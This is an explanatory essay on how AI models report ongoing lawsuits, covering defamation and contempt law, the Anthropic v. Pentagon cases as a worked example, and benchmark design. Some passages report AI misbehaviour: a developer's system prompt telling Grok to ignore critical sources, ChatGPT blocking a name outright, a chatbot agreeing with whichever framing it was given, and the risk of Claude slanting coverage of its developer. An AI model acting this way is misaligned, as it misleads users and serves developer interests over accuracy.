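Until officials named a suspect, the accurate answer was "The FBI is looking for the gunman and has not named anyone. An earlier report of a suspect in custody was wrong." If a user had supplied a name from social media, the assistant should have said that officials had not confirmed it, without repeating the name.

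Prosecutors charged Robinson with aggravated murder on 16 September and published text messages in which, they said, he admitted the shooting. The messages are strong evidence if they are genuine, but he had still only been charged, not convicted. An accurate answer that evening would have been "Prosecutors have charged Tyler Robinson with murdering Kirk. They say he admitted it in text messages. He has not entered a plea." If someone asks later, the assistant needs to search again before answering.

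### Defamation and the fair report privilege

Defamation is, roughly, a false statement to a third person that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, the person suing must also show fault. Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* explains that a private person usually must show negligence. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

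Someone who repeats a false accusation can be as liable as the person who first made it, even if they add "allegedly" or "according to a neighbour". That rule would make court reporting almost impossible, so most US states recognise a fair report privilege, which protects a fair and accurate account of an official proceeding even if the accusation turns out to be false. English law has a similar privilege for fair, accurate and prompt reports of hearings in open court.

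The American version has conditions that affect how an assistant should write:

- **The reader must be able to tell that the statement comes from an official source.** In *Dameron v. Washington Magazine* (1985), a magazine had written that air traffic controllers were partly to blame for a plane crash. A federal appeals court refused it the privilege because it had not attributed the claim to an official record, though the magazine won on another ground.
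- **The writer may need to have used the record.** In *Bufalino v. Associated Press* (1982), another appeals court held that a news agency couldn't rely on official records that it found only after publication.
- **The account must be accurate.** "Prosecutors charged Reed" fits a charge, but "Reed stole" doesn't.
- **A complaint may not count.** Some states withhold the privilege until a judge has acted on the complaint, because otherwise anyone could file a false one and then publicise it safely.

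Whether the privilege can cover an AI's answer is an open question, but there is a good argument that it should. Its purpose is to let the public learn what courts and officials do, and in many states it isn't limited to journalists. An assistant that opens the charging document, summarises it correctly and links to it has done what a reporter would do. The argument is much weaker when the assistant answers from training alone, because the developer would struggle to show which record the model used, if any.

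The American cases described here won't easily settle the point. ChatGPT's account of the complaint was false, and the attorney general had not sued Wolf River, so neither OpenAI nor Google could claim to have reported a proceeding accurately.

### What courts have decided about AI

In Munich, two publishers sued Google over an AI Overview that linked them to scams. In Delaware, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over false statements that he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. The table gives the latest known position in these two disputes and the five above.

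| Dispute | Latest known step | As of | What it decides about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanning, Ireland | He has sued BNN and Microsoft; no outcome reported | June 2024 | Nothing |
| Bernklau, Germany | The authorities turned down his criminal complaint | August 2024 | Nothing about Microsoft's civil liability |
| Wolf River v. Google, Minnesota | A federal judge returned the case to state court because Google had missed a deadline | January 2026 | Nothing |
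| Publishers v. Google, Munich | A court granted a temporary injunction; Google says it will appeal | July 2026 | The overview counts as Google's own statement, in a ruling that isn't final |
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia | A judge granted OpenAI summary judgment in May 2025; no appeal reported | July 2026 | The claim failed on its particular facts |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware | A judge refused to dismiss the case | July 2026 | The claim can proceed |
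| Holmen's complaint about OpenAI | Pending, with Ireland's data protection regulator in charge, according to noyb | November 2026 | Nothing |

The judge ruled against Walters for three separate reasons: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. Riehl had seen disclaimers, according to the ABA Journal, and he concluded that the output was false before acting on it. "A court ruled that AI companies can't be sued for defamation" would therefore be a serious misreading of the decision. The case would have been much harder for OpenAI if Riehl had believed the summary and published it.

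The Munich court took a different view of warnings and rejected Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, Connor reports for the German broadcaster DW. According to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*, the overview had confused the publishers with other companies suspected of fraud. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search made after the publishers had sent Google a legal warning returned much the same answer. The decision is a preliminary ruling by a regional court, so calling it "German law" would go too far.

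An assistant that copied the account of the facts in the Delaware opinion, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, could easily present Starbuck's allegations as findings, because at this stage a judge must assume that the complaint's factual claims are true. Judge Adams (2026) warns that the court "will not necessarily use terms like 'alleged' throughout". Starbuck alleges, for example, that Google's AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams held only that this was possible and took no position on whether Starbuck's claims were viable. She distinguished *Walters* because the judge in that case had ruled on evidence that both sides had exchanged, and because Starbuck alleges that he had warned Google beforehand.

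Another open question is whether Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, also protects AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* says it may not apply if the AI's words count as the company's own. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You?*, argue that it does not protect them. Neither the *Walters* decision nor the Delaware opinion depended on Section 230.

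### The presumption of innocence and British contempt law

The presumption of innocence requires the state to prove guilt, and it mainly binds courts and officials. In *Allenet de Ribemont v. France* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because senior French police officers had told a press conference that a newly arrested man was behind a murder. A private company's chatbot doesn't have the same legal duty, but it should follow the same practice because a reader may take its words as a verdict.

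In Britain, a publication that creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to an active case can be contempt under the Contempt of Court Act 1981, whatever the publisher intended. A criminal case normally becomes active when police make an arrest or a court issues a warrant, and stays active until the proceedings end, for example by acquittal or sentence. The act protects fair and accurate reports of public hearings if they appear promptly and in good faith, unless the judge has ordered a delay.

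The greatest danger for an assistant is adding background about the accused that could prejudice a jury. Suppose police in Leeds arrest a man for robbery and a user asks who he is. The assistant might find an old robbery conviction and mention it to be thorough. That fact is true and public, but a juror who read it might assume he had done it again. Until the case ends, the assistant should keep to the charge, the hearing dates and what the jury has heard in open court.

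The act covers communications "addressed to the public at large or any section of the public". That description fits a search summary seen by thousands of people fairly well, but fits a private reply to one user less well. British courts don't seem to have decided whether such replies are covered. A developer would be unwise to assume they aren't, because a thousand users can ask the same question during a trial.

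Other rules protect identities. People who report sexual offences in England and Wales have lifelong anonymity, and judges can prohibit the naming of children. In *Bloomberg v. ZXC* (2022), the UK Supreme Court held that people under criminal investigation can generally expect privacy until prosecutors charge them. An assistant can break an anonymity rule without writing a name. If one article gives a victim's village and another gives her father's job, an answer that includes both may identify her. Journalists call this jigsaw identification, and assistants are especially prone to it because they merge many sources.

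American law is much more permissive. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled that a newspaper could not be held liable for printing a rape victim's name that it had lawfully obtained from a police report. Many American newsrooms still choose to leave such names out, and an assistant should too.

### When to name the accused

A developer can avoid most of these risks by having its assistant refuse to discuss accusations, but that also hides public facts. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian local politician. ChatGPT had earlier described him as guilty in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. Blocking his name stopped the false story, but it also kept ChatGPT from discussing his record in office or anyone else called Brian Hood. OpenAI has said it can't filter out only the false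 information about a person, according to heise online.

Liability may push developers further in this direction. *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (Manic, 2026) predicts that answer engines will stop naming businesses they can't clearly identify. That would have spared the Munich publishers. Withholding a name is reasonable when there is real doubt about identity, but it is a poor response when a powerful company faces a well-documented charge and threatens to sue.

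Withholding a suspect's name can also do harm by leaving room for false ones. After three girls were killed in Southport, England, in July 2024, police did not name the 17-year-old suspect. A false name spread online, along with the claim that he was an asylum seeker, and riots followed. A judge then let the media identify him, partly because continued secrecy would allow more misinformation to spread. If an order forbade naming him before then, an assistant couldn't lawfully have given his real name, but once police had said the name online was false, it could have reported that.

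An assistant is justified in naming someone accused of wrongdoing when officials have publicly charged them, no restriction applies and their identity matters to the public. If prosecutors charge a mayor with taking bribes from a city contractor, voters need to know who she is. The assistant should give her name, the charge and her denial, even if her lawyer calls the case political. Her power is a reason to report the accusation, but it doesn't make the accusation more likely to be true. A reliable newspaper's published investigation can justify naming a powerful person before any charge, provided the assistant attributes the claims and says that nobody has brought charges.

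An assistant should be more reluctant to repeat accusations against private people than against public figures. A user who asks how shoplifting cases usually end doesn't need the name of a teenager from last week's local news. If a landlord asks whether a prospective tenant has "ever been in trouble", a matching name in an arrest report is poor evidence that the tenant is the person arrested, and the charge may have been dropped since. The assistant should explain both problems rather than present the report as an answer.

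Naming the accused is also sometimes the fairest way to treat them. Suppose a user writes, "I heard Daniel Reed went to prison for stealing tips", but a jury has acquitted him. If the assistant refuses to discuss Reed, the user will keep believing something false. The assistant should reply, "No. A jury acquitted Daniel Reed of that charge in May."

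## A worked example: Anthropic's two cases against the Pentagon

Suppose a user asks an assistant in early December 2026, "Did the courts say the Pentagon can blacklist Anthropic?" Anthropic, which makes Claude, has brought two cases against the government. One court ruled mostly for Anthropic and the other for the Pentagon, so a simple yes or no would mislead.

The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms, which barred the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses", and on 26 February 2026 Anthropic publicly refused. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, told military contractors to stop all commercial activity with the company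 and ordered his staff to label it a "supply chain risk", which lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. As of September no other American company had received this label, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a case history in Clearinghouse's free archive of civil rights lawsuits.

The department applied the label under two laws, Section 3252 and Section 4713. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 label, along with the wider bans, in a federal trial court in San Francisco. Section 4713 comes from a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing, and challenges to labels applied under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The two cases have almost identical names, so an assistant should identify them by number, 26-cv-01996 in San Francisco and 26-1049 in Washington.

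### The timeline

The San Francisco dates come mainly from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Washington dates come from Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site that links to the court's opinion.

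| Date in 2026 | Where | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Pentagon | Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk; Anthropic received notice the next day |
| 9 March | Both courts | Anthropic filed its two cases |
| 26 March | San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction against the Section 3252 label and the wider bans |
| 8 April | Washington | The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 label while the case continued |
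| 27 August | San Francisco | Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims and permanently blocked the label and the bans |
| 25 September | Washington | The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Washington | Anthropic asked the court for a rehearing, including by all its judges |

The most recent source on the rehearing request is a 20 November article on the legal site Lawfare, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), which treats the request as undecided. If an assistant finds nothing newer, its as-of date is 20 November.

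### Which rulings are in effect

Lin refused the government's request to pause her August ruling for seven days. The government had appealed her March injunction, but the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, put that appeal on hold until the Washington case ends. Clearinghouse's page on the San Francisco case describes the appeal as ongoing in October but lists the case as closed, which a careless reader could take to mean that the dispute there is over.

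The government also had 60 days, until 26 October, to appeal against the August ruling. Clearinghouse last updated its summary on 19 October, so the summary isn't enough to establish whether it did. The assistant should check the docket for a notice of appeal. An appeal doesn't suspend an injunction unless a court grants a stay.

In Washington, the Section 4713 label has been in force since March. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against court interference in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) mentions that the panel delayed its September decision. This would be normal, since appeals courts usually hold back the mandate while a party can seek a rehearing. The delay should make little practical difference,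 because the panel left in place a label that was already in force.

The word "blacklist" could refer to at least four different things, and the answer differs between them.

| What the user might mean | Can the government do it, on the latest evidence? |
|---|---|
| Stop using Claude in the Pentagon's own systems | Yes. Even Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier |
| Keep contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon | Yes, under the label that the D.C. Circuit upheld |
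| Forbid military contractors to do any business with Anthropic | No. Lin cancelled and blocked that order |
| Make every federal agency drop Claude on the president's instructions | No. Lin blocked this too, though an agency can still lawfully end a contract |

The two rulings conflict more over the Constitution than they seem to, and less over the supply chain laws. Lin held that Anthropic didn't meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. According to 杨's Chinese news report, *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, that definition covers only adversaries who might sabotage or infiltrate government systems. 杨 also reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority had no objection to Lin's conclusion but held that Section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive.

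However, Lin found that the government had violated the Constitution by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech and by denying it due process, meaning a fair chance to respond beforehand. The D.C. Circuit found neither violation, so the different laws the courts applied only partly explain their different outcomes.

### How the sources mislead

An assistant that searched in late August would have found *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The headline is fair to the San Francisco ruling, but "designation" sounds as if there were only one, so a reader would conclude that Anthropic no longer carried the label at all. Lin also applied the words "illegal and baseless" to "the broad measures imposed on Anthropic", which included the wider bans.

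Four weeks later, headlines reported that Anthropic had lost. Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026) and Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) both describe the Washington result correctly, but neither headline indicates that the August ruling still stands. The Defense News article is a Reuters story that also appears on three related military news sites, so the four copies count as one source. Press Rundown is much less well known, but it explains that a judge had found the other label unlawful.

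Statements by officials added to the confusion between the two rulings. On 2 September Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary and a defendant in the San Francisco case, said Anthropic was "back on the right side" with the administration (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*). A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo had justified the label, said it was still in place. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) covers both remarks. Michael was right about the Section 4713 label, though Lin had cancelled the other one a week earlier. Lutnick was describing a political relationship, so his remark did not show whether contractors may use Claude.

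Anthropic's statements are accurate but selective. After losing in September, the company said it disagreed and pointed out that another federal court had found the parallel label unlawful. The company argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That phrase is the losing party's argument, so it needs attribution. The Pentagon declined to comment on the petition, but its silence isn't evidence for or against the argument.

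AiSeek's *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review* (2026), which appears to be machine-written, dates the label to March 2023. That can't be right, because defence agencies only began using Claude in 2024. The page looks reliable because it lists three sources and gets the 2–1 vote right, but an assistant has no reason to cite it when court documents give the date.

Good sources make mistakes too. The Chinese report is useful on the two laws, but it names Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson as the author of the majority opinion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote it, and Henderson dissented. Clearinghouse describes Henderson as arguing that Anthropic "did" fall within the law's definition of a risk. That argument would support the ruling against Anthropic, which she dissented from, so the word "not" is probably missing. An assistant that can't open the dissent should report that she dissented and leave out her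 reasons.

Counting supporters would also be a poor way to judge the case. In April outside groups filed more than a dozen briefs for Anthropic in Washington and one for the government, yet the government won.

### Two bad answers

An assistant that relied on August's coverage might write:

> No. A federal court ruled that the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic was illegal and permanently blocked it. The judge found that the government was punishing the company for its commitment to AI safety. The Pentagon now has to let its staff use Claude again.

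This answer has four errors:

- "No" leaves out the label that the D.C. Circuit later upheld.
- "The Pentagon's blacklisting" treats one label and the wider bans as everything the Pentagon did.
- "Its commitment to AI safety" is flattering and inaccurate. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising its position.
- Nothing in Lin's ruling requires the Pentagon to use Claude.

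An assistant that relied on September's coverage might make the opposite mistakes:

> Yes. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, overturning an earlier ruling by a San Francisco judge. The court confirmed that Anthropic is a threat to national security, so federal agencies and defence contractors can no longer do business with it.

Only the date and the result in Washington are right:

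- The D.C. Circuit did not overturn Lin's ruling. It doesn't hear appeals from San Francisco, which go to the Ninth Circuit.
- The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that using Claude in its systems posed a risk. That is a ruling about the department's evidence, not the court's own finding that Anthropic is a threat.
- The last clause describes the bans that Lin blocked.
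- The answer omits the dissent and the rehearing request, so the result sounds final.

Combining the two into "One court backed Anthropic and another backed the Pentagon" would be balanced, but it wouldn't tell a contractor whether it can use Claude.

### A good answer

> Partly. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and two courts ruled differently. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld one label, 2–1, and rejected Anthropic's claim that the government was punishing its speech. So the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. On 27 August a judge in San Francisco ruled the other label unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism. She also blocked a ban on military contractors doing any business with the company. Anthropic has asked the full Washington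 court for a rehearing, and I found no decision in reports up to 20 November. I couldn't confirm whether the government has appealed the August ruling.

The table gives the reason for each part.

| Words in the answer | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Partly" | It answers the question at once, and either "yes" or "no" would be wrong about one label |
| "under two laws, and two courts ruled differently" | It explains why the user may have seen contradictory headlines |
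| "upheld one label, 2–1" | "Upheld" is correct because the court decided the merits, and the vote shows that the judges disagreed |
| "rejected Anthropic's claim" | Without it, the answer would give only the retaliation finding that favours Anthropic |
| "can therefore keep Claude out" | It gives the practical effect and limits it to Pentagon work |
| "ruled the other label unlawful" | Lin granted summary judgment, so "likely" or "for now" would understate the ruling |
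| "found that the government had retaliated" | "Found" attributes the conclusion to the judge, which matters because another court disagreed |
| "blocked a ban on military contractors" | A company that sells to the Pentagon needs to know that it can still use Claude in other work |
| "no decision in reports up to 20 November" | It gives the date of the evidence and doesn't claim that nothing has happened since |
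| "I couldn't confirm" | A reader can check this gap on the docket |

The answer leaves out the contract dispute, the names of the laws and the judges' names. A user who wants them can ask. The answer also puts the Washington ruling first, although it came later, because the user asked what the Pentagon can do.

### Will the full court rehear the case?

A user may well ask next whether Anthropic will win the rehearing. The D.C. Circuit first has to agree to rehear the case, which requires a majority vote of its active judges. Rehearings by the full court are "not favored" under the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The federal appeals courts typically hold only a few dozen a year, so the base rate is well below 1%.

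That figure is too low for this case, since most losing parties never ask for such a rehearing and most appeals raise nothing of wider importance. Morse argues that a rehearing is likely here because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to act, but we would also need to know how many similar requests it refused to conclude that it probably will. Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling on the Constitution also make a rehearing more likely than usual.

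*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress had other threats in mind. Both points are arguments that the ruling was wrong, but courts often decline to rehear cases that critics think they got wrong.

A reasonable forecast would be:

> I'd put the chance of a rehearing at roughly 30 to 50%, but it's hard to predict, and that figure is my judgement, not a calculation. Full-court rehearings are very rare, but this case has a dissent, national importance and a conflicting ruling in California. A Lawfare article in November argued that a rehearing is likely. If the court agrees to rehear the case, Anthropic could still lose, and the label would stay in force in the meantime unless the court suspended it.

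The last sentence prepares the user for a likely headline. When the D.C. Circuit grants a full-court rehearing, it normally cancels the panel's judgment, and some reports would probably present that as a victory for Anthropic over the label itself.

### When Claude is asked about Anthropic

Claude's developer, Anthropic, is a party to both cases. Claude's constitution lets Claude consider legal, financial and reputational harm that its own behaviour could cause Anthropic. Using this exception to soften the account of a court defeat would be a misuse, because an accurate report of a public ruling isn't the sort of harm it covers. Otherwise, the constitution says Anthropic's interests should get no special weight when Claude informs or advises people, and that Claude should help with a critical news story about Anthropic as readily as with one about another company. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids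 its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in its own right.

A developer can also influence such answers through the system prompt. In its notice to Claude Opus 5 about the June export controls, Anthropic asked for a fair account, but a developer could use the same method to get a slanted one. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or President Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval.

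There is less evidence of bias without such an instruction. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for several manipulative habits and concluded that some favour their own developer's products. But recommending a chatbot is a different task from summarising a ruling, and those models are now old. No published test seems to measure how models describe their developers' lawsuits, so nobody can say how biased Claude is about this one, or in which direction. It might overcorrect by leading with every defeat to prove its independence.

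Switching to another assistant doesn't remove the problem, because other developers also have interests in the dispute. Clearinghouse's copy of the San Francisco docket shows that Microsoft, which makes Copilot, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's request for emergency relief. Anthropic's disclosure to the court lists Google and Amazon Web Services as affiliates, but Google's Gemini also competes with Claude. OpenAI is a direct rival. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity, so it would be false to report that "OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in court."

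Claude is right to disclose the conflict, but disclosure isn't enough. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they gave even higher figures than when they didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. It isn't known whether a language model would react as the advisers did. But Claude's readers may also discount too little, since they can't tell from a disclosure which sentence to doubt or by how much.

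The disclosure is more useful if it gives readers a way to check the answer. Claude could begin the good answer with "Anthropic, which made me, is a party to both cases, so I've linked both rulings." The rest of the answer should stay the same, because the Pentagon's lawyers should already be able to accept every claim in it as an accurate account of what the courts did. Readers can't check a probability against a court document, so on Anthropic's chances, Claude would do better to leave out its own percentage, give the considerations on both sides and attribute the prediction of a rehearing to Morse.

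## Testing assistants on cases that are still moving

One good answer about Anthropic's two cases doesn't show how an assistant would handle future lawsuits. Only a test can show that, and live cases are hard to test because the correct answer can change between the day someone writes a question and the day an assistant answers it. Most designers of legal tests avoid this problem. They give the model a fixed passage, such as a contract clause or a case description, and many assume that the relevant law is still valid, as *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) points out. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026) similarly criticizes one leading test for mainly measuring legal knowledge and reasoning "in idealized settings".

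### Tests built on court records and legal questions

The nearest thing to a test on live cases is *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026), which had 12 models each summarise the documents from 100 real lawsuits. The records came from Clearinghouse, the civil rights archive that also covers Anthropic's cases, and ranged from roughly 24,000 to 380,000 words. Eighty-three of the cases began in 2025, and many were still going on. The researchers compared each summary with one by a Clearinghouse expert, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and the terms of any settlement.

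The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 59.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Its precision was 66.6, so about two thirds of the details in its summaries matched the expert's. Its recall was 55.3, so it included just over half of the details the expert recorded. Most of the other models also left out more than they got wrong. Gemini nearly always gave the right filing date, but all the top models did very badly on settlements. Settlement terms appeared in only eight of the 100 cases, usually near the end of the record, where the latest event in a live case will also be.

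Recall rose by 28 points on average when models read a record in chunks and updated the checklist after each one, but wrong details from early chunks tended to persist. In a live case, such a detail could be an order that a later document reversed.

*GAVEL* provides little evidence about how well models answer the question users ask most, which is where the case stands now. Case status isn't on the checklist, so Dou and colleagues scored it only together with other facts the checklist doesn't cover, and the best model got 17.3 out of 100 on that whole group. They also supplied the documents, so the models didn't have to search for them. When a record was too long for a model, they cut text from the end of each document, which is where judges usually state the result.

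Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested whether AI products could find the law. Law firms wrote 200 research questions with model answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who had produced them. Three specialist legal products scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%, which is too close to rank them. On a broader score that also covered citations and presentation, lawyers working without AI got 69%, below all four products. ChatGPT's citations were generally weaker than the specialists' but better on questions that needed the most up-to-date information. Vals AI links this to ChatGPT's web search, which an assistant would also need for a live case. Companies had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, so the results may overstate how well the industry's products perform.

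An assistant can score well on a legal test overall and still get a recent change wrong. In March 2025 SCOTUSblog's *We're not there to provide entertainment. We're there to decide cases* repeated a 2023 test of ChatGPT on 50 questions about the Supreme Court. ChatGPT got 21 right in 2023. In 2025 GPT-4o got 29, o3-mini 36 and o1 45. Most of the questions were about history, procedure and old decisions, but one depended on a recent change. o1 said the Court had no formal ethics code, although it had adopted one in 2023. GPT-4o, which had the lowest total of the three, was the only model to mention the code.

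Several of GPT-4o's mistakes were in details that nobody had asked for. When asked why the Supreme Court doesn't allow cameras, it supported its answer with a remark it falsely attributed to Chief Justice John Roberts. An evaluator should therefore grade the background in an answer as well as the part that responds to the question.

### Tests built on the news

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a May 2026 audit in which the company put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and collected 12,542 answers. About 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. ChatGPT made errors in 9% of its answers, Gemini in 25%, Claude in 41% and Grok in 43%. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, puts the overall error rate for election questions at nearly 36%. Forum AI also claims that 90% of election answers were flawed, but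 that figure includes partisan lean and citations of outlets controlled by foreign states, so it isn't a measure of accuracy.

Claude had the best average source quality in the audit, yet more than four in ten of its answers contained an error. An evaluator who checked only whether answers cited good outlets would have missed those errors.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) measures how often 11 leading chatbots repeat false claims about the news. In January 2026 they did so more than 28% of the time. The design is poorly suited to lawsuits because it uses ten claims that NewsGuard can prove false, while an allegation in a live case is often neither proved nor disproved. It would also give a perfect score to a chatbot that denied every claim.

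Questions about how to vote resemble questions about live cases because the answers go out of date and people act on them. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a study for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. The study covered 151,872 answers from seven AI platforms about 63 election races. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. These figures come from NPR's account, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises. Counting harmful errors separately would also be useful in tests on live cases, since giving a wrong date for an old hearing matters much less than telling a company to ignore a law that is in force.

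In a non-profit's test, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports Anthropic's objection that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it got comparable results on the website. Evaluators can avoid this argument by testing the app the public uses.

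None of these tests follows a set of lawsuits and repeats its questions as the dockets change. Suzgun and colleagues used same-day news, and the BBC/EBU study included fast-moving stories, but neither was about court cases. No published test seems to track lawsuits this way, though one may have gone unnoticed because new legal tests appear often, including *Legal Research Bench* (2026) in October. Developers may also run such tests privately.

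### Why even-handedness is not accuracy

When Bloomberg asked Anthropic about Forum AI's audit, a spokesperson asked to see the data and said that Anthropic trains Claude to be politically even-handed. That is a fair reply to the audit's findings on bias, but it doesn't address the factual errors.

Anthropic tests even-handedness with paired prompts. A model receives two requests from opposite sides of the same political topic, such as one to argue for a policy and one to argue against it. A grader can then compare the replies without knowing which facts are true. It looks at their depth and engagement, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether the model refused either request.

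Suppose an evaluator uses this method on the delivery law on Friday, the day after the stay. The evaluator asks in one prompt why the judge was right to block the law, and in another why she was wrong. An assistant that missed the stay could write two thoughtful replies of equal length, both incorrectly telling the user that the state can't enforce the law. It would still get full marks for even-handedness.

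A grader looking for symmetry might also mistake an accurate assistant's replies for biased ones and mark them down. After the trial, in which the judge found that the pay figures were already public, one user asks why the judge found this, and another asks why the judge found that the figures were secret. The assistant should explain the finding to the first user and correct the second, so its replies will differ in length and tone.

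Forum AI's results show that an accurate chatbot isn't always even-handed. ChatGPT had by far the lowest error rate in the audit as a whole, but when Forum AI gave each chatbot the prompts "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy", ChatGPT agreed with whichever claim it was given. Claude and Gemini dealt with both fairly.

Paired prompts can still be useful for live cases if the grader compares facts instead of tone. For example, a state employee and a delivery company could each ask whether the law is in force. The two answers should give the same rulings, dates and legal effect.

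### How to build a test on live cases

The work has five steps:

1. Choose cases by stage and court.
2. Write an answer key in which every answer has a start and an end date.
3. Ask the questions on fixed dates and again after each docket event.
4. Add questions with false premises, and questions about settled cases, as controls.
5. Grade status, stage, attribution, confidence and omissions separately.

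A simple way to choose cases is to fill a grid. The rows could be five stages: a new complaint, a preliminary ruling, the wait for a trial, an appeal, and a return to the lower court after an appeal. The columns could be four court systems: federal, a large state's, a small state's, and another country's. One case in each cell makes 20. The evaluator should draw them at random from court records, because cases picked from the news will mostly be famous.

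For the delivery law, part of the answer key might look like this:

| Question | Correct answer | Holds from | Holds until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the state enforce the law? | No, a judge has barred it for now | Monday, 10 a.m. | Thursday, 1 p.m. |
| Can the state enforce the law? | Yes, for now, because an appeals court stayed the judge's order | Thursday, 1 p.m. | The next order that changes this |
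| Has a court finally decided whether the law is valid? | No | The day the lawsuit began | Final judgment |

The stay changes the answer to the first question but not to the last. An assistant that mistakes the stay for a final win will correctly say that the state can enforce the law but wrongly say that a court has upheld it. A lawyer should write each answer and attach the docket entry that supports it, and a second lawyer should check the answer.

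The evaluator should ask within a day of each event and again a week later. If an assistant misses a court's stay when asked on Friday but reports it the following week, the news was probably slow to reach its search results. If it still misses the stay, the cause is probably something else, such as a poor search. The evaluator should also ask on fixed dates when nothing has happened, because otherwise an assistant that always announced a recent change would look good. Each question should start a new conversation, and the evaluator should save the answer, the time and the pages the assistant opened. Since answers vary between attempts, it also helps to ask more than once, as Vals AI did by submitting every question at least three times.

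Every question with a false premise needs a matching question with a true one, or an assistant could do well by disputing everything. Suppose an appeals court has stayed a judge's order. An assistant should correct the premise of "Now that the appeals court has struck down the law, can we delete our records?" but not of "Now that the appeals court has stayed the judge's order, can we delete our records?" Vals AI once wrote a false-premise question by accident when it directed participants to the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four AI products identified the mistake. Vals AI dropped the question because it had not meant to mislead anyone.

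Settled cases should have ended years ago, with no appeal left. An assistant should report them plainly, without warning that things may have changed. These cases also help evaluators detect faults in the test. If scores on them suddenly fall, the cause must be in the assistant or the grading, because the law hasn't changed.

### What to grade

The table shows how the five grades apply to answers about the delivery law on Friday.

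| Grade | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Status | "The state can enforce the law for now." | "The state can't enforce the law." |
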